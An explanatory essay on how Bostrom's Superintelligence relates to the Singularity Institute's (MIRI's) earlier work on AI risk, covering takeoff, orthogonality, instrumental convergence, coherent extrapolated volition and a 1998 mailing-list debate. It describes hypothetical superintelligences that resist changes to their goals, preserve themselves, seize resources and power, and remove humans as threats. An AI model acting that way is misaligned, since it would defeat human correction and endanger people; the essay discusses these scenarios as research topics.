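# How Bostrom's Superintelligence differs from the Singularity Institute's views on AI risk

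## The book, the institute and the people who worked between them

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) is a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what may follow if people build machines with greater general intelligence than their own. Much of it concerns what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to control what such a machine would do (p. vii). Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research group at Oxford University, for nine years when the book came out. An American nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, had been publishing on the danger from such machines since 2001, at first mainly through its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some readers say that Bostrom repackaged the Singularity Institute's ideas. Whether they are right depends a good deal on who wrote what, when, and for which employer.

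### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general cognitive domains. A program that plays only chess does not meet this definition, however well it plays.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, driven by machines improving machines. The idea is older than either institute. Bostrom credits it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

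Takeoff is the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. Speed matters because a project that gets through a fast takeoff may finish before its rivals can respond. It would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to dominate the world, and could use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If no project gets that far ahead, the result is a multipolar outcome, in which several powerful agencies compete after superintelligence arrives.

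An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. So people could survive under a singleton with bad goals and still suffer an existential catastrophe.

### Two institutes and an economist

Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew each other before they had institutes. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of the 1990s that hoped to extend human life and abilities through technology, and they often corresponded. Another member was Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist whom Bostrom later hired.

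Bostrom founded the FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the group had three salaried researchers besides its director in its early years and worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. Its members had discussed the dangers of AI for years, but these became a main research subject only after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest, so he dropped the wider plan and wrote *Superintelligence*. An early manuscript circulated among participants at an FHI conference in January 2011, and the FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. The institute closed in April 2024.

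Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, when he was twenty. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for AI designed so that its goals are and remain good for humanity. The institute began as an engineering project and gradually became a research body. In January 2013 it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had just sold its annual conference to Singularity University, and MIRI (2013) explained that it changed its name to avoid confusion between the two brands. Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" for a different reason. He wrote that it had acquired too many senses and too strong a flavour of techno-utopia to be useful (p. 2).

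Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was a research associate of the FHI and never an employee of the Singularity Institute. In November 2006 he started *Overcoming Bias*, at first a group blog connected with the FHI. Yudkowsky wrote for it at length, and in 2008 the two men debated there whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. The second page of Bostrom's book cites Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double, which were 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer societies, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial societies. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. Bostrom puts little weight on this pattern and looks for stronger grounds.

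### What they published before 2014

Most of the dates below come from Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* and the *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, which lists works on the subject up to 2012.

- 1994: Hanson, "If Uploads Come First", on a society that can copy human minds into computers.
- 1998: Bostrom, "How Long Before Superintelligence?"
- 2001: Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*, from the Singularity Institute.
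- 2002: Bostrom, "Existential Risks".
- 2003: Bostrom, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence".
- 2004: Yudkowsky, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, from the institute, on which goals to give a powerful AI.
- 2006: Bostrom, "What is a Singleton?"
- 2008: Yudkowsky, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk"; Sandberg and Bostrom, *Whole Brain Emulation*, on software that would reproduce a particular brain; Hanson, "Economics of the Singularity".
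- 2009–2010: Carl Shulman, institute papers on arms control, on the motives of AI systems and on emulated brains; Anna Salamon and three co-authors, *Economic Implications of Software Minds*, also from the institute.
- 2012: Bostrom, "The Superintelligent Will"; Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, "Thinking Inside the Box"; Shulman and Bostrom, "How Hard is AI?"; Kaj Sotala, "Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds".
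- 2013: Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"; Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, "Racing to the Precipice"; Muehlhauser and Bostrom, "Why We Need Friendly AI".

Neither institute started the subject, since Hanson's paper is older than both. Bostrom published on superintelligence two years before the Singularity Institute was founded, although Yudkowsky had put out the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996. The two lines of work overlap from 2008, when Yudkowsky's chapter, written in 2005, appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković.

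### Whose view was "the institute's view"?

Yudkowsky co-founded the institute, and his writings are usually taken to represent its position, but they changed over time. He published "The Plan to Singularity" in January 2000 and had marked large parts of it obsolete by September. According to Timelines, he concluded between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, which is the premise of nearly everything he later wrote on the subject. He published much of this later work as blog posts, first on *Overcoming Bias* and from 2009 on *LessWrong*, the forum he started with those posts as seed material. The posts are better evidence of his own views than of his colleagues' views.

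The institute's official statements are shorter, and they changed over time. In 2007 the purpose stated in its tax filings became to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and to help a research community grow. From 2010 the aim was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and, more generally, to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology. In 2013 it became a positive impact from smarter-than-human intelligence, whoever builds it, although the announcement of the institute's new name that January described the mission as unchanged. In a letter to academics, the Singularity Institute briefly argued that machines will surpass people at designing AI, improve themselves, and perhaps set off an intelligence explosion, which would go well if programmers had given them stable and beneficial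 goals. That summary was too short to cover more than one scenario, so it doesn't show that the staff had considered no others.

Salamon and her co-authors wrote about the economics of minds that run as software. Shulman wrote about arms control between states that are close to an intelligence explosion, and about how copied brains might band together. Sotala, a researcher associated with the institute, presented a 2010 conference paper on several pathways to dangerous AI. Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November, wrote surveys for academic readers. Ben Goertzel, the director of research from 2007 to 2010, was more of an outlier. He led work on OpenCog, a project to build general AI that the institute helped to fund. In March 2010 he published his own scheme for choosing an AI's goals, "Coherent Aggregated Volition", a play on the name of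 Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition".

How original the book seems depends on what it is compared with. Several of the institute's staff papers cover the subjects that supposedly set Bostrom apart: copied minds, races between states, and more than one path to superintelligence. A reader who compares the book with Yudkowsky's work alone will therefore find more in it that is new than one who compares it with everything the institute's people wrote. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions, and someone who switches between them when arguing about originality can reach either conclusion.

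### Carl Shulman and the traffic between Oxford and California

Shulman is the hardest author to assign to one side. He studied philosophy at Harvard, attended law school at New York University and worked at a hedge fund before becoming a research fellow of the Singularity Institute. According to a biography at World Transformed from that period, he studied the consequences of different routes to machine intelligence and used evidence such as evolutionary history to judge how feasible they are. Bostrom's second chapter covers nearly the same topics.

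Timelines' *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* shows how the collaboration grew. In November 2008, Shulman posted two pieces on brain emulation on the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating. His institute papers followed in 2009 and 2010. He wrote one of the 2010 papers, "Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity", with Sandberg of the FHI, so the two staffs were working together two years before Shulman's first paper with Bostrom. That paper, "How Hard is AI?", came out in 2012 and examined what human evolution implies about how hard it is to build AI. "Racing to the Precipice" followed in 2013 as an FHI technical report, and a paper on selecting embryos for intelligence came out in February 2014, a few months before the book.

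Shulman seems to have still been on the institute's staff when he first published with Bostrom, in the 2012 paper "How Hard is AI?" The World Transformed biography places him at the "Singularity Institute", the name in use until January 2013. Fabiano and ignoranceprior, in *Carl Shulman*, list the 2012 paper among his work and describe him as a research fellow of MIRI, the name in use afterwards, so he seems to have held the post before and after the renaming. By February 2021, according to EA Forum's *Carl Shulman*, he was a research associate of the FHI and MIRI was a former employer. "How Hard is AI?" is thus both a Bostrom paper and an institute paper, and counting it for only one side would presuppose how the two differ.

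Other members of the institute also worked with Bostrom. Muehlhauser wrote a short article with him in 2013. Yudkowsky wrote a handbook chapter with him on the ethics of AI, which was published in 2014 after at least two years in press. On page ix of the book, Bostrom thanks Hanson, Salamon, Shulman and Yudkowsky for extensive discussions, and Muehlhauser and Shulman for especially detailed comments. Alex Vermeer, who had joined MIRI in 2012, helped prepare the manuscript. After the book was published, MIRI released a reading guide, which an online *Superintelligence Reading Group* followed section by section.

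On the same page Bostrom acknowledges that the influences were too many to document in full, and that ideas from the unfinished book entered a wider conversation while outside ideas came in. Because a draft was circulating from January 2011, an institute text from 2012 or 2013 that resembles the book may have influenced Bostrom or been influenced by him. Muehlhauser joined the institute three months after that conference, so his surveys are poor evidence that the institute had an idea first. Its papers from before 2011 are much better evidence, though conversations with Bostrom could have influenced even those.

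### The fifteen chapters

Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, found that it falls roughly into three parts, which match the three words of the subtitle. Bostrom does not predict that a breakthrough is near. The opening chapters deal with routes and timing, and most of the rest with what happens afterwards. The first edition has 260 pages of text before the endnotes.

| Chapter | Subject | Pages | Length |
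|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Past developments and present capabilities | Economic growth, the history of AI, expert opinion | 1–21 | 21 |
| 2. Paths to superintelligence | AI, brain emulation, enhanced biology, brain–computer links, networks | 22–51 | 30 |
| 3. Forms of superintelligence | Speed, collective and quality superintelligence | 52–61 | 10 |
| 4. The kinetics of an intelligence explosion | How fast a takeoff would be | 62–77 | 16 |
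| 5. Decisive strategic advantage | Whether one project would pull ahead | 78–90 | 13 |
| 6. Cognitive superpowers | How an AI could take power | 91–104 | 14 |
| 7. The superintelligent will | How intelligence relates to goals | 105–114 | 10 |
| 8. Is the default outcome doom? | How things could go wrong | 115–126 | 12 |
| 9. The control problem | Limiting what an AI can do or wants to do | 127–144 | 18 |
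| 10. Oracles, genies, sovereigns, tools | Kinds of system and their safety | 145–158 | 14 |
| 11. Multipolar scenarios | Life and work among many competing powers | 159–184 | 26 |
| 12. Acquiring values | How to give a machine values | 185–208 | 24 |
| 13. Choosing the criteria for choosing | Which values to give it | 209–227 | 19 |
| 14. The strategic picture | The order of technologies, races, collaboration | 228–254 | 27 |
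| 15. Crunch time | What to do now | 255–260 | 6 |

Most of the material said to be Bostrom's own is in four chapters: chapter 2 on paths, chapter 3 on forms, chapter 11 on multipolar scenarios and chapter 14 on strategy. They fill 93 pages, or 36 per cent of the text, but this count is approximate. It includes about seven pages of chapter 2 (pp. 23–30) on ordinary AI, the path that Yudkowsky always had in mind, and without them the share falls to a third. It leaves out some pages in chapter 12 (pp. 201–207) on emulated brains and systems made of many agents. It also leaves out chapters 9 and 10, where Bostrom maps control methods. Those would add 32 pages and bring the total close to half the book, but they overlap so much with earlier work on Friendly AI that counting them in full would prejudge how much of the book is Bostrom's own.

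The number of pages Bostrom spends on an idea doesn't show whether it originated with him. He spends about six pages (pp. 211–217) on coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, and four (pp. 87–90) on how a leading project becomes a singleton, a concept Bostrom had published on eight years before the book.

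## The claim that the book repackages the institute's ideas

The most careful version of this claim comes from Ben Goertzel, the Singularity Institute's former director of research, who thought both Bostrom and the institute too pessimistic. *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015) reviews Bostrom's book together with *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a 2015 collection of Yudkowsky's blog posts. Goertzel had also organised a conference at Oxford with Bostrom in 2012, so he knew both lines of work well.

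### Goertzel's argument

Goertzel argues roughly as follows:

1. For about fifteen years Yudkowsky had set out a view of AI very close to Bostrom's, in mailing lists, blog posts and online essays.
2. Every one of the "Big Ideas" in Bostrom's book appeared somewhere in those writings first.
3. Bostrom added detail, analytic rigour and a sober tone, so that people took seriously what had sounded like science fiction.
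4. The book therefore contains little that is conceptually new.

Goertzel thinks restating ideas well is worth doing. He compares the book to a 2010 article in which the philosopher David Chalmers gave a full philosophical treatment to arguments about a technological singularity that Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil had made informally. Chalmers made clear, for example, that the argument works even though "intelligence" is a vague word, because it requires only that better technology can keep improving some important abilities. Goertzel thinks Bostrom did much the same for Yudkowsky's ideas. Goertzel concedes that this isn't quite fair to Bostrom, who "contributed a lot of detailed ideas", but he doesn't list them or explain how a detailed idea differs from a big one.

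The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Goertzel words in two ways. He writes in the body of the review that Yudkowsky had previously articulated every big idea, but in the abstract he writes that nearly all the core ideas appeared in Yudkowsky's thinking "previously or concurrently". The weaker wording doesn't support the conclusion, since two people who reach an idea at about the same time have not repackaged each other's work. Goertzel also says he already knew most of the book's themes from reading so many of Bostrom's own papers. That would explain why little in the book struck him as new, regardless of what Yudkowsky had written.

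### Six tenets, and what the review leaves out

Goertzel lists six tenets that he attributes to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their two institutes alike:

1. Known physics very probably allows superintelligence.
2. A very likely route to it is a machine that improves itself, such as a program that rewrites its own code.
3. People will usually find it very hard to predict where a self-improving superhuman mind will end up.
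4. A human-level AI that starts with human-friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably end up with different ones.
5. A self-modifying superintelligence will most likely pursue goals that have little to do with human values.
6. Quite likely it would end the human race, since it would have no more reason to care about people than builders have to care about the ants under a construction site.

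He accepts the first four, partly accepts the fifth and doubts the sixth.

The fourth tenet does not describe Bostrom's view well. In chapter 7 Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them (pp. 109–110). On that view the main danger is an AI that starts with the wrong goals and then protects them. Yudkowsky held the same view, and illustrated it with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. The institute did worry that programmers might fail to build a system that could keep its goals stable while rewriting itself, but that is an engineering problem, not a prediction about where such minds usually drift. The list describes the two men's shared outlook more accurately than it describes their arguments.

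Goertzel explains that he will discuss only the parts of the book that bear directly on existential risk, since a thorough analysis would be longer than the book. This limit largely determines his result. The second tenet mentions one route to superintelligence, whereas Bostrom examines five. None of the six tenets concerns a world of many competing powers, an economy of copied minds or the order in which technologies arrive. A reader looking for differences from Yudkowsky would start with the chapters on these subjects. For instance, Goertzel complains that Bostrom gives too little attention to the protection that advanced AI could offer against other dangerous technologies, but Bostrom discusses this in chapter 14 (pp. 230–231).

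Goertzel could fairly answer that he chose the parts that matter. The book became famous for its discussion of the danger from AI, and a book's central argument can be borrowed even if a third of its pages are original. His finding may be right about the central argument, but it isn't evidence about the rest of the book.

### Blunter versions

An anonymous reviewer for the website Doof Media wrote in November 2015 that the book "says nothing that hasn't been said before" and that many of its most interesting sections come almost verbatim from Yudkowsky. The reviewer thought the book's purpose was to lend credibility to a disreputable subject, since critics could dismiss Yudkowsky as a high-school dropout who wrote Harry Potter fan fiction but couldn't do the same to an Oxford professor. The reviewer considered this a useful service and recommended the book.

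One passage in the review works against its thesis. The reviewer notices that Bostrom spends a long section on Robin Hanson's society of emulated minds, finds that this contradicts the main argument about rapidly self-improving AI, and concludes that Bostrom included it to borrow Hanson's academic standing. A simpler explanation is that Hanson was attached to the FHI and his work interested Bostrom. In any case, a long section on Hanson's ideas doesn't restate Yudkowsky's, so it supports the charge that the book contains nothing new, but not the charge that its contents came from the Singularity Institute.

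The best-known phrase comes from a comment on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which described *Superintelligence* as "Eliezer with the serial numbers filed off and an Oxford logo added". The comment responded to a June 2022 post. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argued that people should be wary of relying on Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger, because his record as a forecaster was mixed at best. Another commenter replied that the description was inaccurate and that at least some of the main ideas had passed from Bostrom to Yudkowsky, citing a mailing-list exchange from 1998. A further comment suggested influence from Yudkowsky to Bostrom. Its writer had once assumed that Bostrom invented the terms in chapter 4, where he gives an equation for the speed of takeoff, but then found some of them in Yudkowsky's 2008 debate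 with Hanson, including "resource overhang", a stock of unused resources that an AI could quickly put to use.

Originality mattered in that discussion because some participants thought Yudkowsky had earned more trust by inventing the arguments. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky had developed many of the early arguments, but replied that an unusually innovative thinker isn't necessarily a reliable judge of probabilities. Similarly, whether the arguments in Bostrom's book are sound doesn't depend on who made them first.

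"Serial numbers filed off" also implies that Bostrom hid his sources, which is false for the large ideas. He names Yudkowsky in the text and, in chapter 4, quotes his remark that people misjudge AI progress because they treat the gap between a village idiot and Einstein as the whole scale of intelligence (p. 70). The blog post *Book Review* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that Bostrom relies on Yudkowsky so heavily that he crowds out other important thinkers. The borrowed terms in chapter 4 are a better example of borrowing that readers miss.

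Bostrom's Oxford affiliation affected who got the credit. The Doof Media reviewer noted that journalists mentioned Yudkowsky only in connection with Bostrom. In a case study published by the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, Oxford presented the book as part of an investigation led by Bostrom at the FHI, and listed new safety policies and philanthropic funding for AI safety among its effects.

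### The argument the two men share

The best evidence for the repackaging claim is in chapters 7 and 8, where Bostrom argues that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence (p. 115). He argues that the first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it shape the future to suit its goals. Those goals need not include human welfare. It would be much easier to build a machine that cares only about calculating digits of pi than one that cares about human flourishing, so without a special effort the first superintelligence may have a similarly pointless goal. Even with such a goal, it would have reason to gather as many resources as possible and to remove threats to its plans. People are a possible threat, and they depend on resources that the machine could use.

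Bostrom calls the principle behind the second step the orthogonality thesis and the principle behind the third the instrumental convergence thesis. Yudkowsky accepted both well before 2014, and the argument as a whole is recognisably the one the institute had been making.

Goertzel had attacked that argument in a 2010 essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea". He objected that the institute's staff often called disaster highly probable or almost certain when they had shown only that it was possible. In his 2015 review, he found no sentence in which Bostrom says outright that disaster is probable, but thought that this undertone was there "throughout wide swaths of the book". He pointed to the title of chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?", and to the absence of a matching chapter on utopia. If Goertzel is right about the undertone, Bostrom differs from the institute only in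 presentation. If Bostrom is taken at his word, his claim is weaker than the institute's and so easier to defend.

### Orthogonality

According to the orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be (p. 107). A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach one's ends, so the word does not imply wisdom or decency.

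Bostrom named the thesis in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), which chapter 7 follows closely, but he had the idea earlier. In "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), he described a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible and that would resist any attempt to change that goal. *Book Review* wrongly credits the 2014 book with introducing this example.

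On the institute's side, Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) that an AI would not become selfish in the human way unless something in its design made it so. This is related to Bostrom's thesis but more hopeful, since it implies that a well-designed AI need not rebel. Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* comes much closer to the thesis. In it, he described human minds as a tiny part of a vast space of possible minds and warned readers not to assume that an AI from elsewhere in that space would share human aims. He wrote the chapter three years before it was published, but Bostrom's paperclip paper is still earlier. The philosophical root goes back to the eighteenth century, when David Hume argued that reason alone doesn't supply people with ends. Bostrom discusses the resemblance in his 2012 paper but maintains that his thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory.

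Goertzel thinks the orthogonality thesis has no practical significance because it only concerns what is possible "in principle." He points out that thermodynamics also allows in principle for a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody worries about that. He also argues that engineers will design and teach real AI systems, so they won't be random draws from the space of possible minds. But Bostrom uses the thesis mainly to argue against assuming that a very intelligent machine would automatically be good. To predict a machine's goals, he considers what its designers intended, what it inherited if someone copied it from a human mind, and what nearly any agent would need (p. 108). Goertzel's objection has more force against the further claim that a careless project would probably produce a machine with a pointless goal. That claim depends on how people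 actually build AI, so the orthogonality thesis can't establish it.

### Instrumental convergence

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom argues that a few such goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them (p. 109). He discusses preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources (pp. 109–114).

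Goertzel correctly traces this argument to "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro used the economic theory of rational choice to argue that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and gather resources unless their makers took steps to prevent it. Bostrom credited him in the 2012 paper and objected mainly to the word "drive", which suggests a human urge. Omohundro ran his own company in California and has advised the institute, but he was not on its staff. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore both got this part of the shared core largely from a third person.

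The institute did have part of this idea earlier. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. Bostrom uses the same scenario in chapter 8 (p. 123). Other writers attribute the basic idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The example shows how a harmless goal could lead an AI to acquire resources in dangerous ways, but it is only one case, and Omohundro supplied the general argument. Carl Shulman then wrote an institute paper about Omohundro's drives in 2010, two years before Bostrom named the thesis.

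Goertzel doubts the thesis itself. He argues that in a struggle among powerful AI systems, those free to create very different successors might beat those that insisted on preserving themselves and their goals. He also complains that phrases such as "a wide range" of goals could mean ten per cent or one per cent. Both are reasonable criticisms of Bostrom, and they apply equally to Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

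### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what goals to give a superintelligence. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer to the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agree. Programmers would specify a method for finding the right values instead of writing the values down themselves. Moral philosophers had already proposed that what is good for a person is what that person would want if fully informed. Yudkowsky extended this kind of theory to all of humanity and used it to design an AI's goals.

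Bostrom presents the proposal as Yudkowsky's in chapter 13 (pp. 211–216) and repeats several of Yudkowsky's reasons for it, including that it leaves room for moral progress and gives people less reason to fight over whose values the first superintelligence will have. He then adds objections and alternatives. One alternative is to tell the machine to do whatever is morally right, using its intelligence to find out what that is. Another is to let it carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes only in ways that are morally permissible (pp. 217–220). Bostrom doesn't commit to any of them. He groups them all as examples of "indirect normativity", his name for leaving some of the choice of values to the machine. He ends the chapter by advising designers to look for a reliable scheme before a perfect one (p. 227).

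This is the clearest example of an idea that started at the institute, and Bostrom openly credits its source. Chapter 8's argument for danger doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's proposal, because a reader could reject the proposal and still accept that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be catastrophic.

### The messages of 1998 and 1999

In the exchange cited on the EA Forum, Yudkowsky and Bostrom discussed whether anyone needs to give a superintelligence its morals. It took place on the Extropians' mailing list about nineteen months before Yudkowsky founded the institute. Yudkowsky was nineteen, and Bostrom, at the London School of Economics, was twenty-five.

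Yudkowsky argued that if something really was the moral thing to do, a superintelligence would see the reasons for it and follow them. Bostrom disagreed: "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral." He pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and he saw no level of intelligence beyond which wickedness becomes impossible. A sufficiently intelligent machine might recognise good and bad without being motivated to act on that knowledge. He therefore thought people should build strong moral drives into it, along with a high value on human survival.

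On 6 December 1998 Yudkowsky (1998) quoted this passage and called it "exactly the wrong answer". He wrote that programmers should make the AI look for correct answers rather than give it a particular set of them. He asked what would happen if the programmers got the values wrong, or if two of the values conflicted. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined an AI that applied an overly rigid definition, forbade people to change themselves and kept them alive for ever in unbearable boredom. He also thought it would be immoral to make sure the machines were kind to humans if morality required something else.

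Bostrom (1998) replied the next day, proposing that people define a moral system that gave great weight to their own survival, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He thought the risk of a rigid definition was "pretty slim" and that safeguards could reduce it further, such as a clause letting humans overrule the other rules by democratic decision. He hoped to write a paper over Christmas on how to control a superintelligence. A day later, in a message to another member, Bostrom summed up his approach as choosing values for the machines so that they "wouldn't *want* to hurt us".

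The forum commenter called Bostrom's side of this an early version of the orthogonality thesis. That is roughly correct, although Bostrom's 1998 claim was narrower. He allowed that a superintelligence would understand morality and denied only that it would necessarily care about it. He did not say that it could have almost any goal. The commenter also pointed out that, in the same thread, Yudkowsky was in a hurry for superintelligence to arrive, while Bostrom argued that the 150,000 people who die each day had to be weighed against all those who might ever live. Bostrom developed that argument in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste".

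Yudkowsky's side of the exchange has had less attention, but he saw an important problem before Bostrom did. His boredom example is an early case of what chapter 8 calls perverse instantiation, in which a machine fulfils the wording of its goal in a way its makers would hate (pp. 120–122). In 1998 Bostrom thought sensible safeguards could probably deal with this, but in 2014 he devoted several pages to showing why simple safeguards fail. The case for danger in *Superintelligence* needs both Bostrom's argument from the exchange, that intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives, and Yudkowsky's, that good motives are very hard to write down.

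They also disagreed about whether a superintelligence would have goals at all. In a February 1999 thread called *Posthuman mind control*, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he could write an AI that would work without initial goals, and that superintelligences probably had no goal systems. Bostrom (1999) replied that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, which requires goals. Goertzel's main complaint in 2015 was that both men treat an intelligent machine as something that maximises a reward. On this evidence, Bostrom already held the view underlying this, that intelligence serves goals, while Yudkowsky was still arguing against it.

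Yudkowsky went on disagreeing through that winter's exchanges and came round only in the early 2000s, so the messages don't prove that Bostrom changed his mind. In 2008 blog posts, Yudkowsky described the change as slow and as something he had resisted. But the messages do rule out the simple story that Yudkowsky had the ideas and Bostrom later wrote them up. Bostrom had been working on the subject separately for some time. In August 1998 he had posted a definition of superintelligence for an *FAQ* (Bostrom 1998), and it already left open whether a superintelligence would be an AI, a network of computers or an augmented human brain.

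The book also retains Bostrom's position from the 1998 exchange. He told Yudkowsky that he would favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, and that the universe had enough resources for everyone to be generous. In chapter 13 he imagines that morality turns out to require converting all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure. He suggests letting the machine do this almost everywhere but keeping the Milky Way for humans (p. 219). On the preceding pages he discusses telling the machine to do what is morally right, which is close to what Yudkowsky had wanted in 1998.

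### What the acknowledgments show

Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky and three of his colleagues on page ix, but this doesn't show which ideas came from whom. It isn't evidence that he agreed with them either, since he also thanks Hanson, who rejected the view that a single AI project was likely to outgrow the rest of the world.

Some overlap was probably unavoidable in so small a field. Haggstrom (2014), a Swedish mathematician writing shortly after the book came out, estimated that only about ten people were working seriously on the control problem, and named Bostrom and Yudkowsky as the two best known. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wrote a handbook chapter together, covering topics from ordinary machine learning to machines more intelligent than people, and it is hard to tell which of them contributed what.

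Yudkowsky describes the book fairly neutrally. In a short reference entry written with others, he calls it the original book-length introduction to the basics of AI alignment theory, the study of how to give AI systems the right goals. Goertzel could accept that description, since an introduction normally presents ideas that a field already has. But it treats those ideas as the shared property of the field, while Goertzel treats them as Yudkowsky's.

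### Three questions

The word "repackaging" combines several charges, which need not all be true. Testing the claim on the rest of *Superintelligence* means asking three questions about each idea.

1. Who had the idea first?
2. Does Bostrom's conclusion differ from the institute's?
3. How much does the book's argument depend on the idea?

Establishing who had the ideas first requires dates. The comparison should include people outside both institutes, as Omohundro's paper shows, and the Singularity Institute's whole staff, not only Yudkowsky.

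Whether Bostrom borrowed an idea is a separate question from whether he drew the same conclusion from it. For example, Yudkowsky offered coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a Friendly AI, while Bostrom treats it as one candidate among several. The two men agree on orthogonality and instrumental convergence but differ in how confidently they predict disaster.

The third question is needed because a chapter's length is a poor measure of its importance. Chapter 7 is only ten pages long, but without its two theses the case for danger in chapter 8 fails. An original chapter could be much longer and matter far less if Bostrom's main conclusions didn't depend on it.

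## Several paths to superintelligence, and the case of brain emulation

In his second chapter, Bostrom examines five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He returns to emulation in chapter 14 to ask whether people who worry about AI should want emulation to come first. Singularity Institute staff had been discussing that question since at least 2009.

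### The five paths

Artificial intelligence here means software that isn't a copy of any particular brain (pp. 23–30). Bostrom thinks it is possible partly because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who have foresight should be able to produce it too, though this doesn't settle how long they will need. He estimates that repeating the evolution of nervous systems on computers within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations a second, more than another century of steady doubling in computer power would supply. He also points out that our own existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because anyone who wonders about it must live on a planet where it evolved, however rarely that happens. He and Shulman had worked through both points in "How Hard is AI?", so this part of the chapter draws on work from both institutes. The chapter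 also discusses "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for a program that starts out fairly simple and can improve its own design.

Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would (pp. 30–36). Bostrom wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014) that emulation would need very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

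Biological enhancement would make people more intelligent (pp. 36–44). Bostrom expects the largest gains from embryo selection. He and Shulman estimate that picking the best of ten embryos would add 11 to 12 IQ points, and picking the best of a hundred about 19. The gains could be much larger if laboratories learned to grow sperm and eggs from the stem cells of selected embryos. They could then complete several generations of selection in a few years, though the resulting children would still need two decades to grow up.

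Brain–computer interfaces are implants that connect a brain directly to a machine (pp. 44–48). Bostrom doubts that they would give healthy people much that a screen couldn't provide without surgery. The retina already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and the slow step is interpreting the data. Sending thoughts from one brain to another would also be hard, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

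Networks and organisations could let groups of people solve problems that no individual could (pp. 48–50). Bostrom finds it hard to believe that the internet would simply "wake up" one day, but thinks that many small improvements could add up.

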